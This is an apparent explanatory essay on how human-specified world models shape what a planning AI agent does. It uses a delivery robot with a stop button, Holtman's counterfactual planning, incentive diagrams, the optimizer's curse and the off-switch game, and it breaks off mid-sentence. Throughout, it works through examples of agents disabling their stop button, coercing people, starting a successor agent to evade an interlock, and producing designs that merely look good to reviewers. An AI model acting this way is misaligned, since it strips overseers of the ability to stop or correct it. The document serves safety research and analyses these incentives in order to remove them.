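# Hand-coded world models as a constraint on what an AI agent can plan

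## What does it mean for an agent to plan in a human-specified world model?

A world model is a machine-usable description of how the state of the world changes after each action. An agent that has one can compare actions before taking any of them. It uses the model to predict the result of each candidate action, then carries out the one with the best predicted result. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds. It also finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and researchers use the term for both video generators and robot controllers.

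A human-specified world model is one whose structure people wrote or can read. Many recent world models are instead neural networks that learn from data, and their internal states often carry no labels that a person could read. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that such a network may compress away information about a hazard or hold it in a form that is difficult to audit. The choice of model matters for safety because a planning agent weighs only the consequences that its model represents, so whoever shapes the model has some influence over which plans the agent will choose, without having to foresee each plan.

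### A delivery robot with a stop button

The standard way to write down a planning problem is as a Markov decision process, which Murphy (2024) describes in full in *Reinforcement Learning*. It has four parts. The *state* holds everything about the present that affects what happens next. The *actions* are the agent's options. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The *reward* is the score for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

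One example is a robot that carries parcels in an office building for a ten-step shift. A button on the wall stops it for the rest of the shift. The state consists of the number of steps left, whether the robot is running, and whether a lid covers the button. A running robot can deliver a parcel for a reward of 1, spend a whole step putting a lid over the button for no reward, or wait. At the end of each step in which the button is uncovered, somebody presses it with probability 0.1. Nobody can press a covered button, and a stopped robot earns nothing more.

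The transition function is the world model. The *planner* is the procedure that searches it for actions that lead to a high expected number of parcels. It could score all 59,049 sequences of ten actions. Dynamic programming, the usual method for a small and fully known model, is quicker because it works backwards from the end of the shift. V(n) is the best expected score with n steps left and a bare button, so V(0) = 0. Delivering is worth 1 + 0.9 × V(n − 1), since the robot is still running afterwards with probability 0.9. Covering the button is worth n − 1, since the robot then delivers a parcel in every remaining step. V(n) is the larger of these two values.

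With five steps left, the expected number of parcels is 4.1 if the robot delivers next and 4 if it covers the button. With six left, it is 4.7 for delivering and 5 for covering, and covering remains better with any larger number of steps. At the start of the shift, the expected total is 9 parcels if the robot covers the button at once, 8.2 if it makes one delivery first, and 6.5 if it never covers the button.

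The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. In this case, the agent covers the button with the lid if the button is bare and six or more steps remain, and otherwise delivers parcels. Nothing in the reward refers to the button. The agent plans to cover it because the model connects the button to stopping, and stopping to lost parcels.

A real robot would not see the whole state. It would have to keep probabilities over possible states and update them from its sensors. Murphy notes that this makes exact planning intractable in general. The division between model, planner and policy stays the same.

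### How people shape the model

People can write the whole model by hand. For the robot, an engineer types in the variables, the rule that a press stops the robot, and the figure of 0.1. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal to check AI systems against formal models of the world, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that engineers have done this for aircraft and self-driving car controllers, because the operating environment was known or controllable. They expect hand-written models to give people the best understanding of what a model assumes and where those assumptions hold, but doubt that people can write accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) say that writing a model by hand for every new situation is impractical in any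 domain.

It takes less work to specify only the model's structure by hand and let a learning system fill in the details. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes this approach. People draw a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow is an influence that the model allows. A learning system then uses the record of past states, actions and next states to learn a prediction function, L, which supplies the probabilities. The robot's engineers might specify that a press depends only on the lid. If the log contains 103 presses in 1,000 steps with the button uncovered, the learned probability is 0.103. But if people press more often when the robot drives fast, the model can't learn this from any amount of data, because the diagram has no arrow from speed to presses.

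How much such a skeleton constrains the agent depends on how detailed it is. In Holtman's diagrams, a single node often stands for the entire state of the agent's environment, so L contains nearly all the detail. People control the connections around L, and in counterfactual planning they can use them to make the planning world (the model in which the agent evaluates its plans) deliberately differ from the best estimate of reality. This is legitimate because a model can serve as a specification as well as a theory. Suppose a model of a dice game gives the score as the sum of two dice, and a player throws two ones and writes down twelve. The model is false if it is a theory of how the game is played, but if it specifies the rules, it still holds and the player has made a mistake.

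The remaining option is to let a machine write the model and have people audit it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes systems in which a large language model writes a program that serves as the world model. Once the program is written, ordinary code computes each transition without the language model, and people can inspect, replay and test it. Much then depends on the auditors. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), which has people check planning models drawn from a language model, acknowledges that the checkers may accidentally certify an incorrect one. Djaffal and colleagues note that a generated model can run without errors and still leave out a relevant participant or action. Such omissions are probably the hardest errors for an auditor to catch, because the auditor has to notice something missing from the model.

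### Hand-coded is not the same as legible

Being hand-coded and being legible are different properties that are easy to confuse. A part of a model is hand-coded if people fixed it and learning cannot change it. A model is legible if a competent person can read and check it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

A machine-written program can be legible even if nothing in it is hand-coded beyond the programming language. *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents* (Da Costa, 2024) proposes that the agent itself learn a sparse Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic dependencies with few arrows, which people may also be able to interpret. Legibility comes in degrees, however. *Research Agenda*, a proposal for machine-made world models in a symbolic language, compares reading one to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which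 few people could do, and none quickly.

It is just as common for a world model to be hand-coded but not legible. In a hand-drawn skeleton around an opaque learned function L, the arrows are hand-coded but L is illegible. A simulator with thousands of constants that engineers tuned over many years may be entirely hand-coded and still be impossible for anyone to check.

Making a model legible can also make it less accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model instead allow a set of behaviours without predicting which one will occur. In the robot's case, "somebody may press the button at any step" would replace the figure of 0.1. That statement is readable and true, but the planner can't use it to estimate how many parcels to expect.

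### Where the model sits in the agent

The same world model can serve quite different purposes depending on where a system uses it. Wang and colleagues distinguish between planning with a model, learning from imagined experience, and using a model to evaluate behaviour.

In the first arrangement, the planner searches the model while the agent is operating. The agent predicts, acts, observes the new state and plans again. It cannot choose a plan for the sake of an effect that the model does not represent, but its actions can still have that effect. For example, a robot whose model does not include noise will never make noise in order to achieve something, but the noise it does make may still wake a sleeping guard.

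How well such an agent plans also depends heavily on the quality of its model. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports an experiment in one small test environment. A planner that looked three steps ahead using a machine-written program scored 7.5, the same as a planner with access to the true rules. A planner that looked two steps ahead using a language model's guesses about the next state scored 0.0, below both random actions (3.8) and a simple rule with no model (5.0). This shows that planning in a bad model can be worse than not planning, although the score of zero may partly reflect replies that the software could not parse and treated as "nothing happens".

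In the second arrangement, the model is a simulator for training. The robot's developers run many thousands of simulated shifts, adjust a policy until it scores well, and install it on the robot. The installed policy makes each decision quickly because it doesn't need to search. The model restricts what the policy can practise and which behaviour earns reward during training, but not what the finished policy can do. The finished policy may never use the model again, although Wang and colleagues point out that it can retain the model's biases. If the policy takes camera images as input, it will still produce some action when an unfamiliar object appears in the corridor, but the developers can't tell from the simulator what that action will be.

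In the third arrangement, another system proposes a complete plan, and a verifier (a procedure that proves or bounds how far a plan or system meets a safety specification) tests it inside the model. If the specification requires the button to stay usable at every step, the verifier rejects any plan that includes the lid, and the robot waits. The check restricts which plans the robot carries out, but not how they are produced. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the system that proposes the plan doesn't have to be interpretable.

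Omissions from the model also have a different effect when the agent plans in the model than when the model is only used to check another system's plans. Suppose parking a trolley in front of the button would keep people away from it, but the model contains no trolleys. A planner that searches this model will never park the trolley there for that purpose. A separate system with a more detailed picture of the building might, and its plan would pass the check.

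### Omission and misprediction

Two kinds of model error matter here. The first is *omission*, where the model leaves out something important. The robot's model includes parcels, a button and a lid, but not people in corridors. If a technician is kneeling on the floor to repair a socket, the model still predicts that "deliver" will produce one delivered parcel and no other change, so the robot drives on. Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure in a robot whose internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may have too little time to brake.

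A *misprediction* is an error in which the model includes something but gets its behaviour wrong. Suppose the engineers enter a press probability of 0.01 when the true figure is 0.1. The planner calculates an average of 9.6 parcels from delivering throughout, against 9 with the lid, so the robot leaves the button alone. It actually delivers 6.5 on average, which disappoints the owner but endangers nobody. The reverse error is worse. If the true probability is 0.01 and the model has 0.1, the robot covers the button, delivers about half a parcel fewer on average, and leaves the building without a working stop. The best plan changes at a probability of about 0.024, so a small mistake in one number can determine whether the button works.

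Planning tends to magnify mispredictions, because a planner takes the option that scores highest, which favours options the model overrates. But somebody can find a misprediction by comparing the predicted rate of presses with the log, and then correct it. If the model omits the technician, there is no entry to correct, and the only sign of the omission, if there is one, is a delivery that failed for no apparent reason.

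### What the dispute is about

Supporters of human-specified models argue that they remove dangerous strategies, because a planner cannot pursue a strategy its model leaves out and a verifier can block plans that are harmful according to the model. People can also see and criticise the model's assumptions. Sceptics answer that any assurance applies only to the model, and that reality will differ from it in ways nobody thought to describe. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one sceptic, Andrew Dickson, who says safety proofs pertain only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model and a verifier only move the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Defenders reply that a model can be reliable without being exact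 or complete. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true and sufficient even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Other sceptics doubt that a very capable agent would stay within the model. Both camps accept that changing the model changes what the agent does. They disagree about whether the strategies it rules out are mostly dangerous ones, and whether people can find and survive the new failures it introduces.

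## How can leaving something out of the model remove a reason to do harm?

Engineers can remove the delivery robot's reason to cover its stop button by breaking the causal chain in its model from the button to lost parcels. They don't have to forbid the robot to touch the button or change its reward for a delivery.

In a simpler version of the example, the shift still has ten steps and each delivery earns 1, but somebody can press the button only at the end of the first step. This happens with probability 0.5, and a stopped robot earns nothing more. If the robot spends the first step disabling the button, it earns nothing in that step and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. If it leaves the button alone, it earns 1 in the first step and has an even chance of earning the remaining 9, so its expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. A planner that has the true model therefore disables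 the button.

Now suppose the engineers give the planner a model in which a press has no effect on the robot's later actions. The planner still predicts a press half of the time, but the robot in the model keeps delivering afterwards. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10, while disabling it is still worth 9 because it uses up a step. So the robot leaves the button alone, and a press in the real building still stops it.

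With the true model, disabling the button increases expected deliveries whenever the probability of a press is above one in nine. In the altered model, disabling it always means one parcel fewer, so a wrong estimate of that probability can't change the plan. The drawback is that the owner gets fewer parcels. The altered model predicts 10, but the robot delivers 5.5 on average, which is 3.5 fewer than it would deliver with the button disabled.

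### Counterfactual planning

Holtman developed this idea into a general design method, counterfactual planning, which describes an agent with two diagrams. The first shows the *learning world*, where the agent acts and gathers data. For a deployed agent, this is the real world. Its true transition function is S, and the agent learns a prediction function L that approximates S. Holtman calls learning perfect if L eventually equals S, and reasonable if L eventually comes close enough for the application, for example by reaching a minimum score on a benchmark. Perfect learning is possible in toy worlds but generally not in complex real ones.

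The second diagram shows the planning world, which the agent's computer can rebuild at every time step. This world starts from the current state, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which Holtman writes as U_p. The agent then takes the action this policy recommends in the real world. The agent is an ordinary planner if the hand-drawn layout around L matches reality, and a counterfactual planner if the layout is deliberately altered.

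The simplest change is to make the planning world end after a few steps. A delivery robot that plans only two steps ahead expects to deliver 1.5 parcels if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it disables it, so it leaves the button alone even though its model of the button is accurate. If it plans four steps ahead, it expects to deliver 2.5 parcels if it leaves the button alone and 3 if it disables it, so it disables the button. A short horizon also rules out every useful plan that takes more steps to produce a benefit.

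Holtman's stop-button agent keeps a long planning horizon. In the learning world, it has two operating modes. In "go" mode it carries out the planner's recommended action, and in "stop" mode it does nothing. Pressing the button permanently switches the agent to stop mode. The planning world has no operating mode. If L predicts a press three steps from now, the planning world will contain a pressed button, but the agent in that world will keep acting, so preventing the press would gain it nothing.

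The same switch is used in two more interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine under set conditions. One stops the agent after a fixed number of steps, in case people can no longer oversee it. The other stops the agent when U_p rises above a limit, U_max, to guard against an intelligence explosion, in which an agent's abilities grow too fast for people to react in time. Following Bertrand Russell's 1938 book on power, Holtman treats U_p as a measure of power, whether that power comes from intelligence or resources.

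For the delivery robot, U_p is 10 at the start of the shift, so its owner might set the limit at 12. If the planner then finds a way to make the parcel counter show a million, U_p jumps past the limit and the robot stops before taking the first step of that plan. The planning world leaves out this interlock too, so the planner has no reason to keep its forecast low. But the interlock can only respond to gains that L predicts. Holtman also points out that an agent might start a second, more powerful agent before reaching the limit. The interlock would stop the first agent and leave the second running, a problem Holtman describes as unsolved.

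### The Byrnes–Holtman exchange

When Holtman presented the method from *Counterfactual Planning* (2021) in a series of online posts, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether anyone could apply it to a learned model. Byrnes expected an advanced agent's world model to be something like an enormous network of probabilistic dependencies, learned from scratch and always changing. If people knew which node stood for "I get turned off", they could block every inference that passed through it, but the nodes in a learned network aren't labeled. Even if people found the right node and deleted it, the system could recreate it by inferring that it could be turned off, without ever having seen that happen. It could also represent the same thing in four unconnected ways, and people would have to find all four.

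Holtman replied that only certain key parts of the planning world are hand-coded, and that the learning system determines only what happens inside the state nodes. L can represent the button in any way, and Holtman expects it to predict presses reasonably well. Nobody needs to find those representations, because the omitted link is outside L, in the layout that connects each predicted state to the agent's next action.

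Byrnes also asked how this differs from building an off switch and not telling the agent about it. Holtman answered that a curious agent will probably discover a hidden switch, and safety then depends on what it does with that knowledge. The stop-button agent can know all about its button, but it has no *direct incentive* to prevent a press, because in the planning world preventing one would not itself raise its expected score.

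Better learning doesn't bring this incentive back. S describes how the environment responds to the signals that the agent's computer sends to its motors. A press changes which signals the computer sends, but S doesn't describe the computer, so even an exact copy of S contains nothing about the agent stopping. Holtman concluded that the direct incentive can return only if L differs from S.

This answers Byrnes's objection for the stop button, because the link that people want to cut runs through a computer they designed. The objection still holds for links that lie entirely in the environment. Suppose the delivery robot gets through a door sooner if it flatters the receptionist, and its engineers want the planner to ignore this. They would have to search L for the connection between flattery and open doors, just as Byrnes described.

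### When L differs from S

Real learning is never perfect, and some errors bring the incentive back. Holtman's first example is an agent that runs a paperclip factory and whose L wrongly predicts that pressing the stop button will set off explosives that destroy the factory. The agent then has a strong reason to keep people away from the button. Similarly, if the delivery robot's L wrongly predicts that pressing the button destroys all the remaining parcels, the values go back to 5.5 and 9, and the robot disables the button. Holtman considers such large and specific errors unlikely, provided that the agent starts with an L already close to S.

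In two further examples, L contains a learned model of the agent's own computer. In the first, L ignores the action that the planner proposes and predicts the result of what the computer would really do in that state. Every proposed action then has the same predicted result, so the planner has no grounds for choosing between them, and Holtman expects the agent to freeze. The outcome is worse in the second, where L weights this faulty prediction and the correct one equally, because stopping then has a partial effect in the planning world. Suppose that, for the delivery robot, the fault matters only after a press, when each planned delivery succeeds half of the time. Disabling the button is then worth 9, while leaving it alone is worth only 1 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 7.75.

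A learning system could make this mistake because its data may not rule it out. The agent's computer chose every action in the agent's record, so a function that works out the action from a model of the computer fits the record as well as one that uses the action it is given. Holtman treats the mistake as a failure of *symbol grounding*, the connection between a symbol in the model and the thing it stands for, because the planner's symbol for "turn left" is no longer connected to the wheels.

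Holtman considers L good if it agrees with S for every combination of state and action, including those missing from the record. Engineers can test this by setting up a situation, forcing an action that the computer would not have chosen, and comparing the result with L's prediction. Random exploratory actions add some of the missing combinations to the record. Preferring simpler functions also helps, because including a needless model of the computer makes a function more complicated.

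The stop button makes the problem harder because a stopped robot does nothing, so its record never contains a delivery after a press. Exploration cannot supply one without bypassing the button. L therefore has to extrapolate to the situation on which the safety argument depends. Data from a thousand presses, each followed by an idle robot, would not be enough to determine whether deliveries ended because the robot was idle or because the button was down. Engineers could settle this on a test rig by disconnecting the stop mechanism and driving the robot after a press.

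Holtman describes a similar gap in a design for an AI system that answers questions about the future. In its planning world the users always see a blank screen, so the system cannot gain by choosing a self-fulfilling answer. In reality the users always see an answer, so the record contains no blank screens to learn from. One remedy is to show a blank screen now and then. Another is to learn from occasions when users saw an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the question at hand as a blank screen would.

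### What a missing arrow removes

Causal influence diagrams provide a general way to check for such incentives. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams like Holtman's, with three kinds of node: the agent's decision, the utility (the score the agent maximises), and everything else. It defines an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable as follows. Suppose the agent makes its best decision, but the variable takes the value it would have had under some other decision, while the best decision's other effects stay the same. If the expected score changes, the agent has an incentive to control that variable.

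In the true model, the delivery robot's best decision is to disable the button, which gives an expected 9 parcels. If it spends the first step on this but the button still works, the expected total falls to 4.5, so the robot has an incentive to control the button. In the altered model, its best decision is to deliver, which gives an expected 10 parcels. The total is still 10 if the button stops working, so the robot has no incentive to control it.

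Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Some choices of numbers create the incentive when there is such a path, but none can without one. This result is useful when people know what affects what but not how strongly, although it means the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. People must also have the arrows right, which Everitt and colleagues note is easier when the arrows follow from the design of the agent and its objective, as they do for a stop button.

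One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. This indirect effect gives the system an incentive to make users more predictable, for instance by stirring up strong emotions. The designers can remove that incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model, trained on the user's original preferences, predicts for each post. The system still has a reason to find posts the user would like, but it no longer gains from changing the user.

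Designers can also reroute an arrow in the model. Holtman considers a paperclip-making agent with a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. Given the choice between making ten paperclips and typing in a new function that pays an astronomically large reward at every step, an ordinary planner types in the new function. It would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. The counterfactual planner uses the current reward function to score every future step in its planning world, so typing in a new function earns nothing there, while making ten paperclips still earns reward. In reality, people can still replace the function, and the agent plans with the new one from then on.

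These diagrams can make an agent look safer than it is, because the single node for the state of the environment also includes the physical button and the metal of the terminal. That node must stay on a path to the reward, or the agent couldn't do anything useful. Holtman gives the example of an agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signal but takes the terminal apart to make paperclips. The suggested remedy is to keep the terminal far from the factory and make sure the agent has cheaper scrap metal nearby.

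The button can matter through the environment in the same way. Suppose that whoever presses it also locks the mailroom for a while, so the robot would make four fewer deliveries even if it kept running. In the planning world, leaving the button alone is now worth 8 parcels and disabling it is worth 9. The robot therefore disables the button, even though its plan still gives no weight to being stopped. Better learning wouldn't change this, because the prediction about the mailroom is true. In the altered model, the robot loses only one parcel by disabling the button, so any other reason to disable it that is worth more than one parcel outweighs that loss.

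Holtman calls such reasons indirect incentives. The most serious example is coercion. An agent might plan to threaten people unless they help it make paperclips, and the threats are more likely to work if it first blocks the way to the stop button. Holtman wants human and automated overseers to watch for this. If they always reach the button first in the planning world, the incentive disappears. If the plan looks very likely to succeed, U_p may exceed its limit, which stops the agent. In the remaining cases the agent is unsafe, so Holtman recommends several independent safety mechanisms and doesn't claim that any of them eliminates the risk.

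Even if no incentive remains, the agent can still affect the variable by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) studies this for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Its method scores each action as if the delicate part had the value it would have had under some default behaviour.

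In a small test world, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary planner pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent that scores its actions as if the person will stay on the path takes the long one. If a random slip by this agent puts the person in the river anyway, it takes the short path and gets 10. The agent responds to where the person is, but it has no reason to push them into the river or pull them out.

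A second experiment used simulated users whose interests shifted towards whatever articles the system showed them. Removing the incentive to shape those interests slowed the drift without appreciably reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unplanned side effects are unlikely to damage it. The simulated users' interests weren't stable, since even random recommendations caused some drift. A wall-mounted stop button is fairly stable, because a robot making deliveries is unlikely to disable it by chance.

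### Keeping people out of the model

To work out the coercion plan, an agent needs a world model in which people respond to threats much as real people do, so an agent with no model of people couldn't work it out. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that work without models of human preferences and behaviour.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is partly about checking an AI system's work. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city, and the design looks good to reviewers. If the system knows about transport but little about people, the reviewers' approval is fairly strong evidence that the design is good. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that looks good to them but is not. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high mark is weaker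 evidence that a student knows the subject if the student prepared by studying past papers.

They also expect programming errors to do more damage in a system that models people. An error that reverses the sign of the objective is worse if the objective describes human preferences than if it describes puzzles. A system that can predict people's mistakes is also close to one that exploits them, and a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

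Leaving human models out of a system has large drawbacks, many of which *Thoughts on Human Models* describes. Somebody has to turn useful work into tasks that make no reference to people, and written specifications of this kind usually leave out things that people care about. Many tasks can't be separated from people. A transport network is for passengers, and even a set of puzzles contains information about whoever wrote it. Modelling people may also be the best way to do some tasks. Supervision is harder too, because a system learns about people when they comment on its reasoning as well as its results, so a system without human models has to do without much of this feedback.

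The idea is therefore most plausible for narrow technical work. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that such work can be valuable. The idea is much harder to apply to general-purpose systems. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI system that learns from human text and video to be much more likely to develop models of people than one that learns in an artificial environment, and large language models learn from human text. Leaving people out of an office robot's model would prevent it from planning threats, but also from planning a route around a technician kneeling in the corridor.

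If L is legible, a less drastic option is to leave people in the planning world but change what they can do there. Holtman suggests giving them powerful weapons or allies that they lack in reality, so that the agent expects to lose any fight and doesn't start one. Engineers could also delete from the planning world weapons that people really have, so that the agent makes no plans to deal with those weapons.

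Such edits can backfire. In Holtman's earlier simulations of an agent with a reward terminal, the people in the agent's planning world had no working terminal and ended up physically attacking the agent. Holtman warns that making these simulated people stronger may make the real agent more dangerous, presumably because it would then have more reason to prepare for an attack.

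## Why might a gap in the model make an agent more dangerous?

Removing the link between the stop button and lost parcels from the delivery robot's model takes away its reason to disable the button, but also its reason to prepare for a stop. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this kind of design "ignorance", because the agent behaves as if an event such as a shutdown were certain not to happen. Such an agent may be dangerous in any job that is unsafe to leave half finished.

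Suppose the robot has to push a loaded trolley up a ramp, which takes three steps. The trolley is still on the slope after each of the first two steps, and if the robot stops there, the trolley rolls back into the corridor. The robot can prevent this by first spending one step hooking the trolley to a safety line, but it then makes one fewer delivery. The engineers know about the hazard, so the reward function subtracts 20 points for a runaway trolley. Somebody presses the button with probability 0.1 at the end of each step.

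Without the line, the chance that the robot stops on the slope is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the expected loss is 3.8 points. A planner with the true model would give up a delivery to avoid that loss. But in the altered planning world, the robot keeps pushing after a press, so the trolley never rolls back and using the line would waste a step. The robot therefore skips the line, and in the real building the trolley runs away on 19% of trips.

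A planner with the true model might also avoid the loss by disabling the button. Both precautions depend on the same knowledge, so an edit that removes one tends to remove the other. The engineers can restore the safe precaution, for example by subtracting points whenever an unhooked trolley is on the slope, or by wiring the stop button to a brake on the trolley. But someone has to anticipate the need for such a fix in every job that is dangerous to abandon.

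The planner likewise gives no weight to effects that its model omits, such as harm to the technician kneeling in the corridor. This would do limited harm if the omitted effects had nothing to do with the reward, but they often result from the same actions that increase it. For example, driving faster delivers more parcels but also makes collisions worse, so a planner whose model contains only the parcels will choose the highest speed available.

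### The optimizer's curse

Mispredictions can mislead a planner even if the model is right on average. Suppose n plans all have the same true value, μ, and the model's estimate of each is μ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. No single estimate is biased, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which usually has a large positive error.

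The size of this effect follows from the distribution of the highest estimate. The highest of n estimates is below some value v only if all n of them are, which has probability F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability that a single estimate is below v. With φ and Φ as the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, the model overrates the chosen plan on average by

σ × n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

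This is 0.56σ for two plans, 0.85σ for three and 1.54σ for ten. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article on decision analysis, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through the derivation. An approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.2σ for 1,000 plans and 4.9σ for 1,000,000. The average grows slowly because it can never exceed σ√(2 ln n), a bound that *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses to show the diminishing returns.

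If the model's estimates are unbiased, the average error (estimate minus true value) on the plan the planner chooses is zero or more, even when the plans aren't equally good and the errors aren't normally distributed. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. Its error is therefore at least as large as the best plan's, which averages zero.

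Real differences between plans weaken the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler considered three plans with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a faulty simulation that had made their original article understate the effect. The average disappointment is 0.85 when Δ is 0, 0.54 when Δ is 1 (the original article had 0.22) and 0.07 when Δ is 3. When Δ is 3, the planner picks the best plan 98% of the time.

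Errors that all plans share also weaken this effect. If the delivery robot's model overstates the battery life by the same amount for every route, all the forecasts are too high but their order is still right. The robot's ten-step shift has 59,049 possible action sequences. If their errors were independent, the robot would overrate the best-looking sequence by about 4.3σ. Most of the sequences overlap heavily, so their errors are not independent and the true figure would be smaller.

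The curse becomes a safety problem, rather than just a source of disappointment, when the model is much less accurate about some plans than others, because the planner then tends to choose the plans with the least accurate estimates. Suppose that the estimates for 1,000 familiar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and those for ten unfamiliar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 5. If all the plans are equally good, the planner chooses an unfamiliar one about 95% of the time. If the unfamiliar plans are two points worse, it still chooses one about 80% of the time.

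### Planners that exploit their models

Engineers noticed this in simulators long before current world models. Roboticists have worried since at least the 1990s about controllers that work only because the simulator's physics is wrong. Joel Lehman and co-authors collected cases from simulated evolution in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase "model exploitation" became standard only after 2018.

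In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often planners choose actions that have a low predicted cost but fail when carried out, using learned models that predict features of camera images. One of their planners samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. They carried out the planner's current plan after every round. In a task that requires going through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The extra search kept lowering the predicted cost while making the plans less likely to succeed.

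Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Keeping actions within the range of the training data helped on the door task. It didn't help on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where most of the actions were ordinary but the model mispredicted the results of the planner's combinations of them. The predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from good ones. On the door task, Tian and colleagues traced the problem to position labels in the training data that didn't match the images.

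More powerful search does not always lead a planner to exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample. For every planner, the predicted score was about two points higher than the score it achieved, and the gradient-based planners showed no clear sign of exploiting the model more than the others. Some of this overestimate came from how the value estimates were fitted, which affected every planner.

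In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a robot arm's grasp would pick up a cube even when the gripper had missed it. Better search can't fix this error. Retraining the model on the failed attempts raised success on the harder problems from 83.4% to 88.6%, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with a second model. If the model were hand-written, a person reading its rule for grasping might well notice that the rule doesn't require contact. But if nobody notices and the rule is part of the hand-coded structure, failed grasps won't change it.

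*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows how hard it is to rule out such errors. It defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. If the agent can choose from all policies that depend only on the current state, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all equally. This remains true if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

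A reversed ranking may involve differences too small to matter, so the paper also derives a horizon within which large reversals are impossible. Suppose the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01. Then, for an effective horizon (roughly, how far ahead rewards still count) of up to 11 steps, one policy can't score more than a point above another in the model but more than a point below it in reality. Extending this guarantee to about 100 steps requires reducing the maximum error to 0.0001, so an accurate model can still be unreliable for long plans.

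By this definition, Holtman's stop-button agent is deliberately given an exploitable model. Leaving the button alone ranks above disabling it in the agent's planning world but below it in the true model, at least by the number of parcels. A reversed ranking is dangerous only if people would prefer the true model's ranking, and they might not, because the reward may not express what they want. But a model with one deliberate reversal will also have others that nobody intended.

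### A wrong model of people

The stop-button agent lets people stop it because it gives no weight to being stopped. Another approach gives the agent a positive reason to accept a stop by having it treat a button press as information about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

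Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits for a rational human, who stops it exactly when U is negative, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot prefers to leave the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

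The result depends on how the robot models the human. If it believes that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5 − 10e, so the robot bypasses any human it expects to be wrong more than 5% of the time. Sometimes that is the right decision, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler who is its only passenger. But a robot that is wrongly confident about U, or wrongly pessimistic about people, will also bypass competent adults.

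For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

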